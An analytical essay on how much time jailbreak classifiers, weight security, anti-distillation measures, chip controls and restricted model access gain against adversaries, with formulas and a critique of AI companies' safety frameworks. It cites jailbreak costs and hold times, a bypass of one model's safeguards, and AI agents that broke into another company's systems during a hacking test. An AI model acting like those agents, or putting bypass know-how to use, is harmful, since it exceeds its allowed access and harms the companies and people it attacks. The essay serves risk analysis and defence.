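| Game copy protection | Pirates | A working crack | Days to months (measured) | Since 2026, a bypass that weakens the PC's security | None to several months (measured) | Publishers, paying players | Launch sales | Not for that game |
| Sabotage at Natanz | Iran | Iran replaces the machines | Unknown | Spare centrifuges | None to some months (estimated) | The saboteurs, others exposed to the worm | Talks that failed | Needs a new attack |
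| Biology classifiers | People seeking help with weapons | A universal jailbreak | 10 minutes to 7 hours of expert work (measured), calendar time unknown | A less protected or open model | None to 8 months (estimated) | Biologists, the developer | Unknown | Yes, for later requests |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | All users | Use of the model while offline | 19 days (measured) | Other public models | None for routine bug-finding, otherwise up to 19 days (estimated) | Customers, defenders | Testing a new classifier | No breach known |
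| Restriction of Mythos Preview | Attackers | Use by outsiders | Under a month against some contractors (measured) | GLM-5.3 | 5 to 7 months (estimated) | Defenders left out | 629 open-source patches by November 2 (measured), other repairs unknown | Anthropic can cut off access |
| Secrecy about cryptographic flaws | Eavesdroppers, forgers | Someone else learns the method | Unknown | Independent research | Unknown | Owners who must guess what to replace | Switching algorithms | Not for recorded messages |
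| Security of model weights | Thieves, including states | One complete copy | Unknown | An open model | Unknown, at most 4 to 8 months for most abilities (estimated) | Developers | Unknown | No |
| Measures against distillation | Rival developers | Enough answers to train on | 1 to 3 hours at Alibaba's peak rate (estimated) | Another company's model | None to 7 months (estimated) | Honest customers, researchers | No defensive work named | No |
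| Chip controls | Chinese developers | Enough chips for a leading model | Unknown | Chips rented abroad | 3 to 6 months (estimated) | Chip sellers | Unknown | Partly, through new rules |
| Late release of GLM-5.3's weights | Everyone except selected partners | A leak | 2 weeks (measured) | A jailbroken closed model | Up to 2 weeks (estimated) | Users of open models | Partners' security tests | No |

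The hold time for Mythos Preview is much shorter than the time gained because only some contractors got in during April, while other attackers had to wait for GLM-5.3. The estimate of the time gained assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have offered the model to everyone on April 7 without safeguards. If Anthropic would instead have added safeguards like those on Fable 5, the restriction gained less time.

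### Estimating the time gained

An analyst can estimate the time gained in five steps:

1. Name one adversary and one capability.
2. List every route by which that adversary could get the capability, including routes the barrier does not cover.
3. Estimate the earliest date on which the adversary could succeed by any route, with the barrier and without it.
4. Subtract one date from the other, using early and late estimates to get a range.
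5. Set a date for deciding whether to drop the barrier or renew it.

Suppose a company releases a model with a dangerous new ability and expects its jailbreak defense to hold for a year. The adversary is a small group that can rent servers. Without the defense, the group would have the ability on the day of release. The group could run an open-weight model with the same ability between months 4 and 8, before the jailbreak expected in month 12, so the defense gains four to eight months. The company should review the defense in month 4 and expect to drop it by month 8, unless tests show that the open models still lack the ability.

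The delay depends on the adversary's equipment. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open model Kimi K3. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models within a year. Someone limited to a home computer might therefore wait until about month 12, unless a hosting service ran a larger open model for them.

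The year is also uncertain. If the defense holds for 12 months on average, and is equally likely to fail in any month that it is still standing, it will sometimes fail before the open model arrives. For an open model that arrives in month r, the average time gained is:

12 × (1 − e^(−r/12))

This gives a delay of 3.4 months if the open model arrives in month 4 and 5.8 months if it arrives in month 8. Using the shorter of the two average times would overstate the delay.

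### When only some attackers switch

Some attackers will not move to an open model when one appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. Suppose a share s of attackers switch in month r, while the rest wait for the jailbreak in month 12. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat both dates as certain. The average time gained is then:

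s × r + (1 − s) × 12

| Attackers who switch | Open model in month 4 | Open model in month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 10 months | 11 months |
| Half | 8 months | 10 months |
| Three-quarters | 6 months | 9 months |
| All | 4 months | 8 months |

These averages count every attacker equally, so they overstate the defense's value if skilled attackers do most of the harm. Suppose only a tenth of attackers switch, but that tenth would cause nine-tenths of the harm. The defense then gains an average of more than 11 months per attacker. Weighting each attacker by the harm they would do gives a better measure of the defense's value, a gain of 4.8 to 8.4 months.

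### The break-even condition

A barrier is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs, including any harm that occurs because defenders also have to wait. In symbols:

u × h × G > c × m + d

Here G is the time gained in months, and h is the harm per month that the adversary would do with the capability. The barrier costs c a month and runs for m months, and d is the harm caused by delaying defenders. The harm avoided for each unit of harm delayed is u. It is 0 if the same harm simply happens later and 1 if the harm of those months never happens. It can exceed 1 if defenders use the delay to finish something that protects people for years.

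In the earlier example of a six-month delay, h was 10, d was zero and the total cost was 18, so the barrier broke even when u was 18/60, or 0.3.

If the company stops paying for a barrier as soon as the barrier stops gaining time, m equals G. If delaying defenders also does no harm, G cancels out and the condition becomes u × h > c. A longer delay then adds value to a barrier that meets this condition but doesn't make one that fails it worthwhile. The length of the delay matters more when the company has to pay most of the cost in advance, as it does when it rebuilds its security to protect model weights.

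When there are several groups of attackers, the left side of the condition is the sum over all of them. Having several groups also changes when the company should drop the barrier. Suppose the barrier costs 3 units a month. If the attackers who don't switch would do 1 unit of harm a month, the company should drop the barrier once the others have switched. If they would do 5 units of harm a month, and u is 1, the company should keep the barrier until the jailbreak appears.

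The input that matters most varies by case. For copy protection it is h, because few sales are left to lose after twelve weeks. For Stuxnet it is G, because analysts disagree about whether Iran lost any time. For weight security and measures against distillation, G depends largely on other developers, because their models provide the easiest remaining route. The value of suspending Fable 5 also depended on G, and on whether the bypass gave access to anything that other models did not already offer. For chip controls the main uncertainty is u, what the United States would do with a lead of a few months. A two-week delay in releasing weights is so short that u is probably close to zero, unless the partners' tests lead to quick repairs.

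In biology, h is the hardest input to estimate, because the attacks that matter most are very rare. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, it fell back to 0.4%.

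That reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, or about 280 to 570 fewer over a delay of four to eight months. The figure is rough because it comes from subtracting one median from another. Classifiers can't be credited with all of it, because the experts were judging several measures together. One of these was keeping models' weights closed, whereas in the example above an open model limits the classifier's delay to four to eight months.

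For Mythos Preview and the secret weaknesses in cryptography, the deciding input is u, which depends on how quickly defenders finish their repairs. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender who gets early access deploys protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the model becomes public:

chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, restricted access gives defenders a one-year head start. Defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, and adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute. The chance that defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the head start ends is 11%, and it would still be 11% if the head start never ended. If defenders worked twice as fast, it would rise to 20%. When adversaries have other routes, spending on faster repairs can therefore help defenders far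 more than restricting access for longer.

Restriction can also make d large. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 13 months on average to replace a restricted model and defenders without access take about 17, so the restriction delays the defenders longer.

### Errors that inflate the estimate

Measurements of effort are easy to mistake for calendar time. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the increase in jailbreaking time "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is a fair description of the work required, but the increase delays an expert by less than a day.

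The lag of open models behind closed ones, like China's lag behind the United States, is not time gained. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. But attackers do not have to wait for an open model if someone publishes a jailbreak for a closed one the day it is released.

The same months can also be counted for more than one barrier. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, both with safeguards that hold, and an open model follows six months later. If either company had left its model unprotected, attackers would have had the ability immediately. Each company can therefore correctly say that defenders would have lost six months without its safeguards. Adding the two claims gives 12 months, although attackers waited only six. To find the combined effect, an analyst has to compare the case where both models have safeguards with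 the case where neither does.

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the lead that chip export controls are meant to preserve. If so, a month of lead recovered by stopping distillation should not also count as a month gained by the controls. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) found a similar problem with layers of protection on biology assistants. In two setups using Claude Opus, the provider's own safeguards accounted for the apparent success in distinguishing requests to allow from requests to block. The safeguard added afterwards lowered the result by 4.3 points in one setup and did not change it in the other.

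Attacks that nobody has revealed make hold times look longer than they are. Suppose people find jailbreaks at a steady rate and a fixed share of them report what they find. Then:

average time to first breach = share reported × average time to first report

If half of the finders stay silent and the first report comes after 12 months on average, the first breach comes after about six months. If three-quarters stay silent, it comes after three. A company does not know what share stays silent, so it should try several values.

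### Published models of safeguard value

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed way to estimate risk from testing effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how many they obtain and how long it takes. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add. The developer then asks how many would-be attackers would keep trying for that long.

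The annual risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The number of attempts a year is a, and each success does damage D. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the risk R with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

Suppose a project takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant and getting past the safeguards adds 60. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 10% would persist for 90, the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the successes. This calculation uses hours of testing properly because it compares them with attackers' patience instead of treating them as a calendar delay.

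The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is used to assess whether the added risk is below a limit, while the five-step procedure is used to estimate how much later an attacker will succeed. In the safety case's equations, an attacker who finds the safeguards too troublesome gives up, but a real one might download an open model instead. A developer can include open models in the background risk, which is the risk that exists without its assistant. But when a better open model comes out, the background risk rises and the assistant appears to add less risk, even if its safeguards haven't changed. The developer would need the procedure's list of routes and dates to see that the delay had ended.

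The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 and harms that take many requests to cause, so it is better suited to estimating how many people give up than how long a determined adversary needs. Analysts could use its distribution of patience to estimate the share of attackers who neither switch nor persist.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example figures, risk takes three months to cross the limit because attackers still have to complete their projects, so a company that repairs its safeguards within a month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open problem.

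*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a general approach from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to hacking. It estimates the harm from several kinds of attack with and without AI, using a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The result is a proportional increase in expected harm. An analyst could estimate the value of a delay by running such a model twice, with different dates for when attackers get the AI, and comparing the harm.

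Commey's model comes closest to the procedure, because it adds up all of an adversary's routes and includes the delay that restriction causes defenders. But its recommendations depend heavily on the assumed inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and compared four policies, from restricted access to releasing the weights with few safeguards. Restricted access was best in 18% of the combinations, compared with 8% when the range of inputs was narrower and 32% when it was wider.

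Nobody has measured several quantities that would narrow these results, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Developers could collect part of this evidence by recording when each defender gets access, when the resulting patch is in use, and which requests from defenders their safeguards refuse.

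## How AI companies justify barriers they expect to fail

Developers decide for themselves how strong most of these barriers should be, and the largest developers publish policies explaining how they decide. The oldest policy discussed here, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April 2026. The framework from xAI (2026), the maker of Grok, took effect on June 30, 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8.

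### Four questions for each barrier

A company that defends a barrier because it delays adversaries should be able to say whom the barrier is meant to stop, how long it should hold, what the delay is for, and what would lead the company to drop it.

The companies distinguish fairly well between types of attackers. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that help novices who have basic technical training create known threats, and its "Critical" level includes models that help experts create new ones. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between people with undergraduate science degrees and well-funded teams. Meta sorts attackers by skill, and Google DeepMind sorts them mainly by resources.

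AI companies say much less about how long a barrier should hold. Anthropic recommends safeguards that are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". By that standard, a jailbreak fixed within days matters less than one that keeps working, but Anthropic doesn't say how long is too long. In December 2025, xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. That rate applies to a fixed set of questions, but a determined adversary can keep rephrasing a question.

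OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures don't show how long an attacker would need to get past the refusals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes developers for usually comparing a model with its predecessor, which shows that the model has improved but not that it is secure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

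Some of the policies mention work that defenders could finish during a delay. OpenAI promises to contribute to better cyberdefense tools once a model reaches its High level for hacking, and to pandemic preparedness once a model reaches its Critical level for biology. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new biological weapons and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. These are good uses of the time, but neither policy sets a deadline for them.

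Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but concludes that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because it expects automated defenses and "social adaptation" to limit the damage after a theft. This argument is less convincing because defenders are slow to repair software. In early November, about seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no patch.

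| Barrier | Whom it should stop | How long it should hold | What the time is for | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Novices, then better-resourced groups as models improve | Companies describe strength, not time | Catching misusers, some help for defenders | A comparable model with weaker safeguards |
| Security of model weights | Mostly attackers other than states, though xAI also names states | Not stated | Little stated | Weaker security on comparable models, or a decision to publish the weights |
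| Measures against distillation | Rival developers | Not stated | Keeping America's lead, in Anthropic's account | Not stated |
| Pauses in a company's own work | Attackers, and the model itself if it misbehaves | Until safeguards are ready | Building those safeguards | Finishing them, or losing the lead |

### When a rival lowers its safeguards

Several of the policies let a company consider what its rivals have released. Like Anthropic's jailbreak scale, these marginal-risk clauses rest on the sound idea that a safeguard cannot delay access to help attackers already have.

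OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival already had.

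As part of its ordinary risk assessment, Google DeepMind may take into account weaker safeguards on similarly capable public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It may also accept less security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if the security matches what other developers apply to similar models. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the framework relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

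Anthropic requires itself to explain more when the risk from the whole industry is high and it justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must describe how its rivals compare, how that affected the decision, what the benefits are and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

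The companies mostly judge whether a model is dangerous against an older baseline. For biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether an attacker could cause the same outcome without general-purpose AI. A rival's release therefore doesn't make a dangerous model count as harmless, though it may reduce the protection that OpenAI or Google DeepMind thinks the model needs.

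### How the clauses can ratchet downward

If every company always stayed above its weakest rival and judged that rival correctly, the clauses could not push safeguards below the weakest rival's level. But companies have to judge one another from outside and can get it wrong. Suppose two companies take turns matching each other's safeguards, and each underestimates the other's by 10%. Protection that starts at 100 falls to 90, then 81, and reaches 53 after six turns, although neither company meant to go below the other.

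A promise to stay ahead helps only if the required lead is large enough. If a company underestimates its rival by a share e and must stay ahead by a share m, each turn multiplies the level of protection by:

(1 − e) × (1 + m)

The decline stops only if the margin, m, is at least e/(1 − e), where e is the error. With an error of 10%, a company must stay 11% ahead of its estimate of its rival's position. With an error of 25%, it must stay a third ahead. OpenAI doesn't specify a margin, but its promise to confirm the facts and share information should reduce errors, as would independent tests of safeguards.

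The overall risk can also grow in small steps. If five companies lower their safeguards one after another, and each raises the total risk by 5%, each can say that its own change was not meaningful, even though together they have raised the risk by 28%.

Safeguards may stay weak after the original reason for weakening them has gone. If one company releases a poorly secured model and two others reduce their security to match, those two can still cite each other as justification after the first company repairs its security. Google DeepMind's clause on weight security would allow this, because it accepts security equal to a competitor's. OpenAI's rule for safeguards would not, because it requires a company to be more protective than its competitor, and two companies can't both meet that requirement. Anthropic also has a clause that could raise safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better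 protection at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

The weakest rival's safeguards can be very weak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July tests, the cheapest universal jailbreak for hacking cost an estimated $24 on Grok 4.5, while the team found none on the two best-protected models. If Grok had been as capable as those models, their developers could have weakened their safeguards a great deal and still had stronger ones than Grok's. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of defenses that some developers already use. Companies that adopted it would have a minimum that didn't depend on the least careful developer.

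A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival's are weak should also distinguish between hosted models, which run on their developer's computers, and open-weight ones. The developer of a hosted model can later repair a weak safeguard, and a company that lowered its own in response may then lack protection that would be useful again. Published weights stay available, so lowering a safeguard that they have made pointless is much easier to justify. OpenAI's clause does not make this distinction.

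OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies releasing Astra by citing stronger protections and the model's better behavior, so OpenAI did not need its clause about rivals. Anthropic's June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* comes closer to a marginal-risk argument. It describes the model's risks, with safeguards, as "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". That benchmark becomes less demanding whenever the rest of the industry becomes less careful.

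### Available elsewhere

Critics can accuse the companies of applying different standards to similar cases, but this is inconsistent only if the relevant facts are the same in both cases.

One such accusation is that Anthropic makes conflicting arguments about leaks. When someone bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that other models could do the same work. When Chinese companies copied Claude, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that dangerous capabilities would spread without safeguards. If other models already have Claude's abilities, copying them should add little danger, and if they don't, a bypass that exposes those abilities should matter.

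Anthropic's best reply is that the bypass and the copying involved different abilities, so it can consistently call one common and the other rare. The bypass exposed a few simple vulnerabilities, and Anthropic tested whether other models could find them. Anthropic says the copying targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", such as programming and using software tools over many steps.

The reply answers the charge of contradiction, but the two claims are not equally well supported. Anthropic published a comparison of Fable 5 with named models, but no similar comparison of what copyists could have learned from Claude and from the next-best model. That difference may be small for some skills, since Zhipu turned to another American company's model when Fable 5's safeguards hindered its work.

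The two arguments also affect each other. In June, Anthropic cited Kimi K2.7 as one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Kimi is made by Moonshot, which Anthropic had accused in February of copying Claude. If the copying helped Kimi gain this ability, then leaks from Claude may have helped create the situation that Anthropic later used to excuse another leak. The June argument is still right about the danger at the time, because the ability was available elsewhere however it got there. But it gives Anthropic no reason to be relaxed about the next leak, which could make other models more capable again.

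### Leaks in hosted and open models

Companies that sell access to their models accept that people will sometimes get past the safeguards. Many of these companies still consider it unacceptable to release a dangerous model openly, because people can remove its safeguards, even though somebody ends up with an unguarded model in both cases.

A developer can repair and monitor a hosted model but not weights on someone else's computer, and the companies' tests reflect this difference. OpenAI tries to measure what an attacker could get out of a model. If it plans to release the weights, it says its testers should, for example, train the model further. Meta promises to update its published risk assessment when it releases the weights of a closed model. Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, and released it in July. The lower rating would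 apply to published weights only if the safeguards survived further training.

A hosted model's advantage over an open one depends on how quickly its developer responds to an attack and how long the attack takes. A developer that excuses leaks in its safeguards because it can monitor and repair its models should therefore publish both times. If it usually takes three weeks to notice an attack that takes two days, its hosted model is little better than an open one against that kind of attack.

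### Slowing rivals and slowing oneself

Anthropic supports chip controls to help maintain America's lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict new models to give defenders time. Critics ask why a company that values time so highly doesn't slow its own development.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Earlier in the summer, it had stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after AI agents in a hacking test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI said it held back some larger training runs for longer and resumed a major one on August 28. It released Astra on September 3.

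These pauses lasted weeks and gave OpenAI time to fix its own safeguards, but they do not show that it would wait for hospitals to patch their software. They also complied with OpenAI's policy only on a generous reading. The company had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In September it described the protections it had built for Astra, but its announcements did not set out a general standard for Critical models.

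Anthropic has been more open about dropping its earlier commitment to pause, and argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. This argument is good when rivals are only weeks behind, because a pause then gains at most those weeks and the careful company loses its influence.

The reply is weaker for a company with a clear lead. Suppose its nearest rival will match a dangerous new ability in seven months. By withholding its model, the leader can keep the ability from everyone outside the company for up to seven months. Chip controls can lengthen the rival's lag and so allow a longer pause. A company that supports the controls to gain time but never uses any of the extra time to pause has gained a commercial advantage and little preparation.

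Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. It promises to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise holds until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are well protected and it is not. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

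The conditions for a pause will rarely hold while OpenAI or Google is close behind, and American chip controls do not slow either company. Anthropic could therefore support controls on China for years without having to pause. Its position would still be consistent, since the controls may be useful for other reasons, but "buying time" describes them poorly unless Anthropic also says who will use the time and for what.

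### Competing with states but not stopping their spies

The companies often cite rivalry with China as a reason to move fast. Yet Anthropic's promise to secure its model weights doesn't cover state hackers who specifically target the company, and Meta promises to prevent theft of its most dangerous models' weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A state that stole a leading model would gain much of the lead that moving fast was meant to protect.

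The companies can reply that they chose these levels of security for a different danger. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security was meant to stop in May 2025, it explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people getting unguarded help with biological weapons, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Google DeepMind also argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. These are reasonable grounds for not planning around state spies when the concern is terrorists using a chatbot.

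The companies' justifications don't address the worry about China. In February, Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments could use copied models for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Stolen weights would serve those purposes at least as well, since they are the original model rather than an imitation. A company that uses this danger to justify moving fast also has to consider it when deciding how much security it needs.

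An AI company can justify barriers it expects to fail by saying that no company yet knows how to keep a determined state out, and that trying would slow it down so much that it would lose its lead anyway. The first claim may well be true, but the second depends on numbers that nobody has published, and a simple example shows that it could be false. Suppose a company is seven months ahead and there is a 30% chance that a state will steal its model and wipe out the lead. Its expected lead is 70% of seven months, or 4.9 months. If it spends one month improving its security and cuts the chance of theft to 10%, its expected lead rises to 90% of six months, or 5.4 months. The month of security work increases the expected lead as long as it cuts the chance of theft to below about 18%.

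This is the strongest of the four accusations, because both halves concern the same adversary and the same model. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security, at RAND's fourth level, for models that can fully automate AI research, but stresses that the whole industry must adopt it. That condition does not excuse the company with the best model, since its model is the one worth stealing. xAI has promised to keep a written security goal that covers state-sponsored attackers, among others. This is an improvement on December 2025, when xAI mentioned only a "motivated non-state actor", although including state-sponsored attackers in a goal is much easier than stopping them.

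### A bypassed model and a legal chip sale

The same questions apply to the US government. In January 2026, the Commerce Department made it possible for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. In June, it restricted Fable 5 because of a single reported bypass.

Chips and jailbreaks differ in relevant ways. The government can count chips, cap their number and stop issuing licenses, and it may gain something in trade talks in return, whereas a jailbreak can spread to anyone within hours, and a worse one may follow.

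But the government was lenient in the case that could have helped adversaries more. The January rule could have brought China several times as much computing power as it could make for itself that year, while Anthropic's tests found that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new. The government may have had evidence that it did not publish. Without such evidence, the two decisions are hard to reconcile as one policy for delaying foreign adversaries. They make more sense as separate decisions, one about trade and one responding to a sudden alarm. The November rule on rented chips has since made chip policy somewhat stricter.

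Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Outsiders could ask for the same kind of process when a company lowers its own safeguards because of a rival.

### What a consistent justification would contain

A company that wants to defend a leaky barrier without special pleading would have to publish:

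- the adversary and the ability it has in mind
- an estimate of the time gained, counting other routes in the same way for its own leaks as for a rival's copying or an open release
- the work that defenders will do in that time, and who will pay for it
- the conditions for weakening the barrier and for restoring it
- how quickly it can notice and repair a failure, if it can repair one at all.

A company with a biology classifier might say that it expects the classifier to keep novices from getting one kind of laboratory help for four to eight months, until an open-weight model can provide it. In the meantime, the company would pay for better screening of DNA orders and publish the results every three months. If a rival's hosted model started giving the same help, the company would report the problem and keep its own classifier while the rival had a chance to fix it. If an open-weight model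 gave the help, the company would loosen the classifier for biologists and spend the savings on screening.

The same company could give different answers for its model weights. It might expect to keep criminals from stealing them for years but a determined state for only a few months, and it can't undo a theft. It would then have good reason to accept more jailbreaks than thefts. It would also have to plan for a state getting the model, and could not justify hurrying by assuming a long lead over that state.
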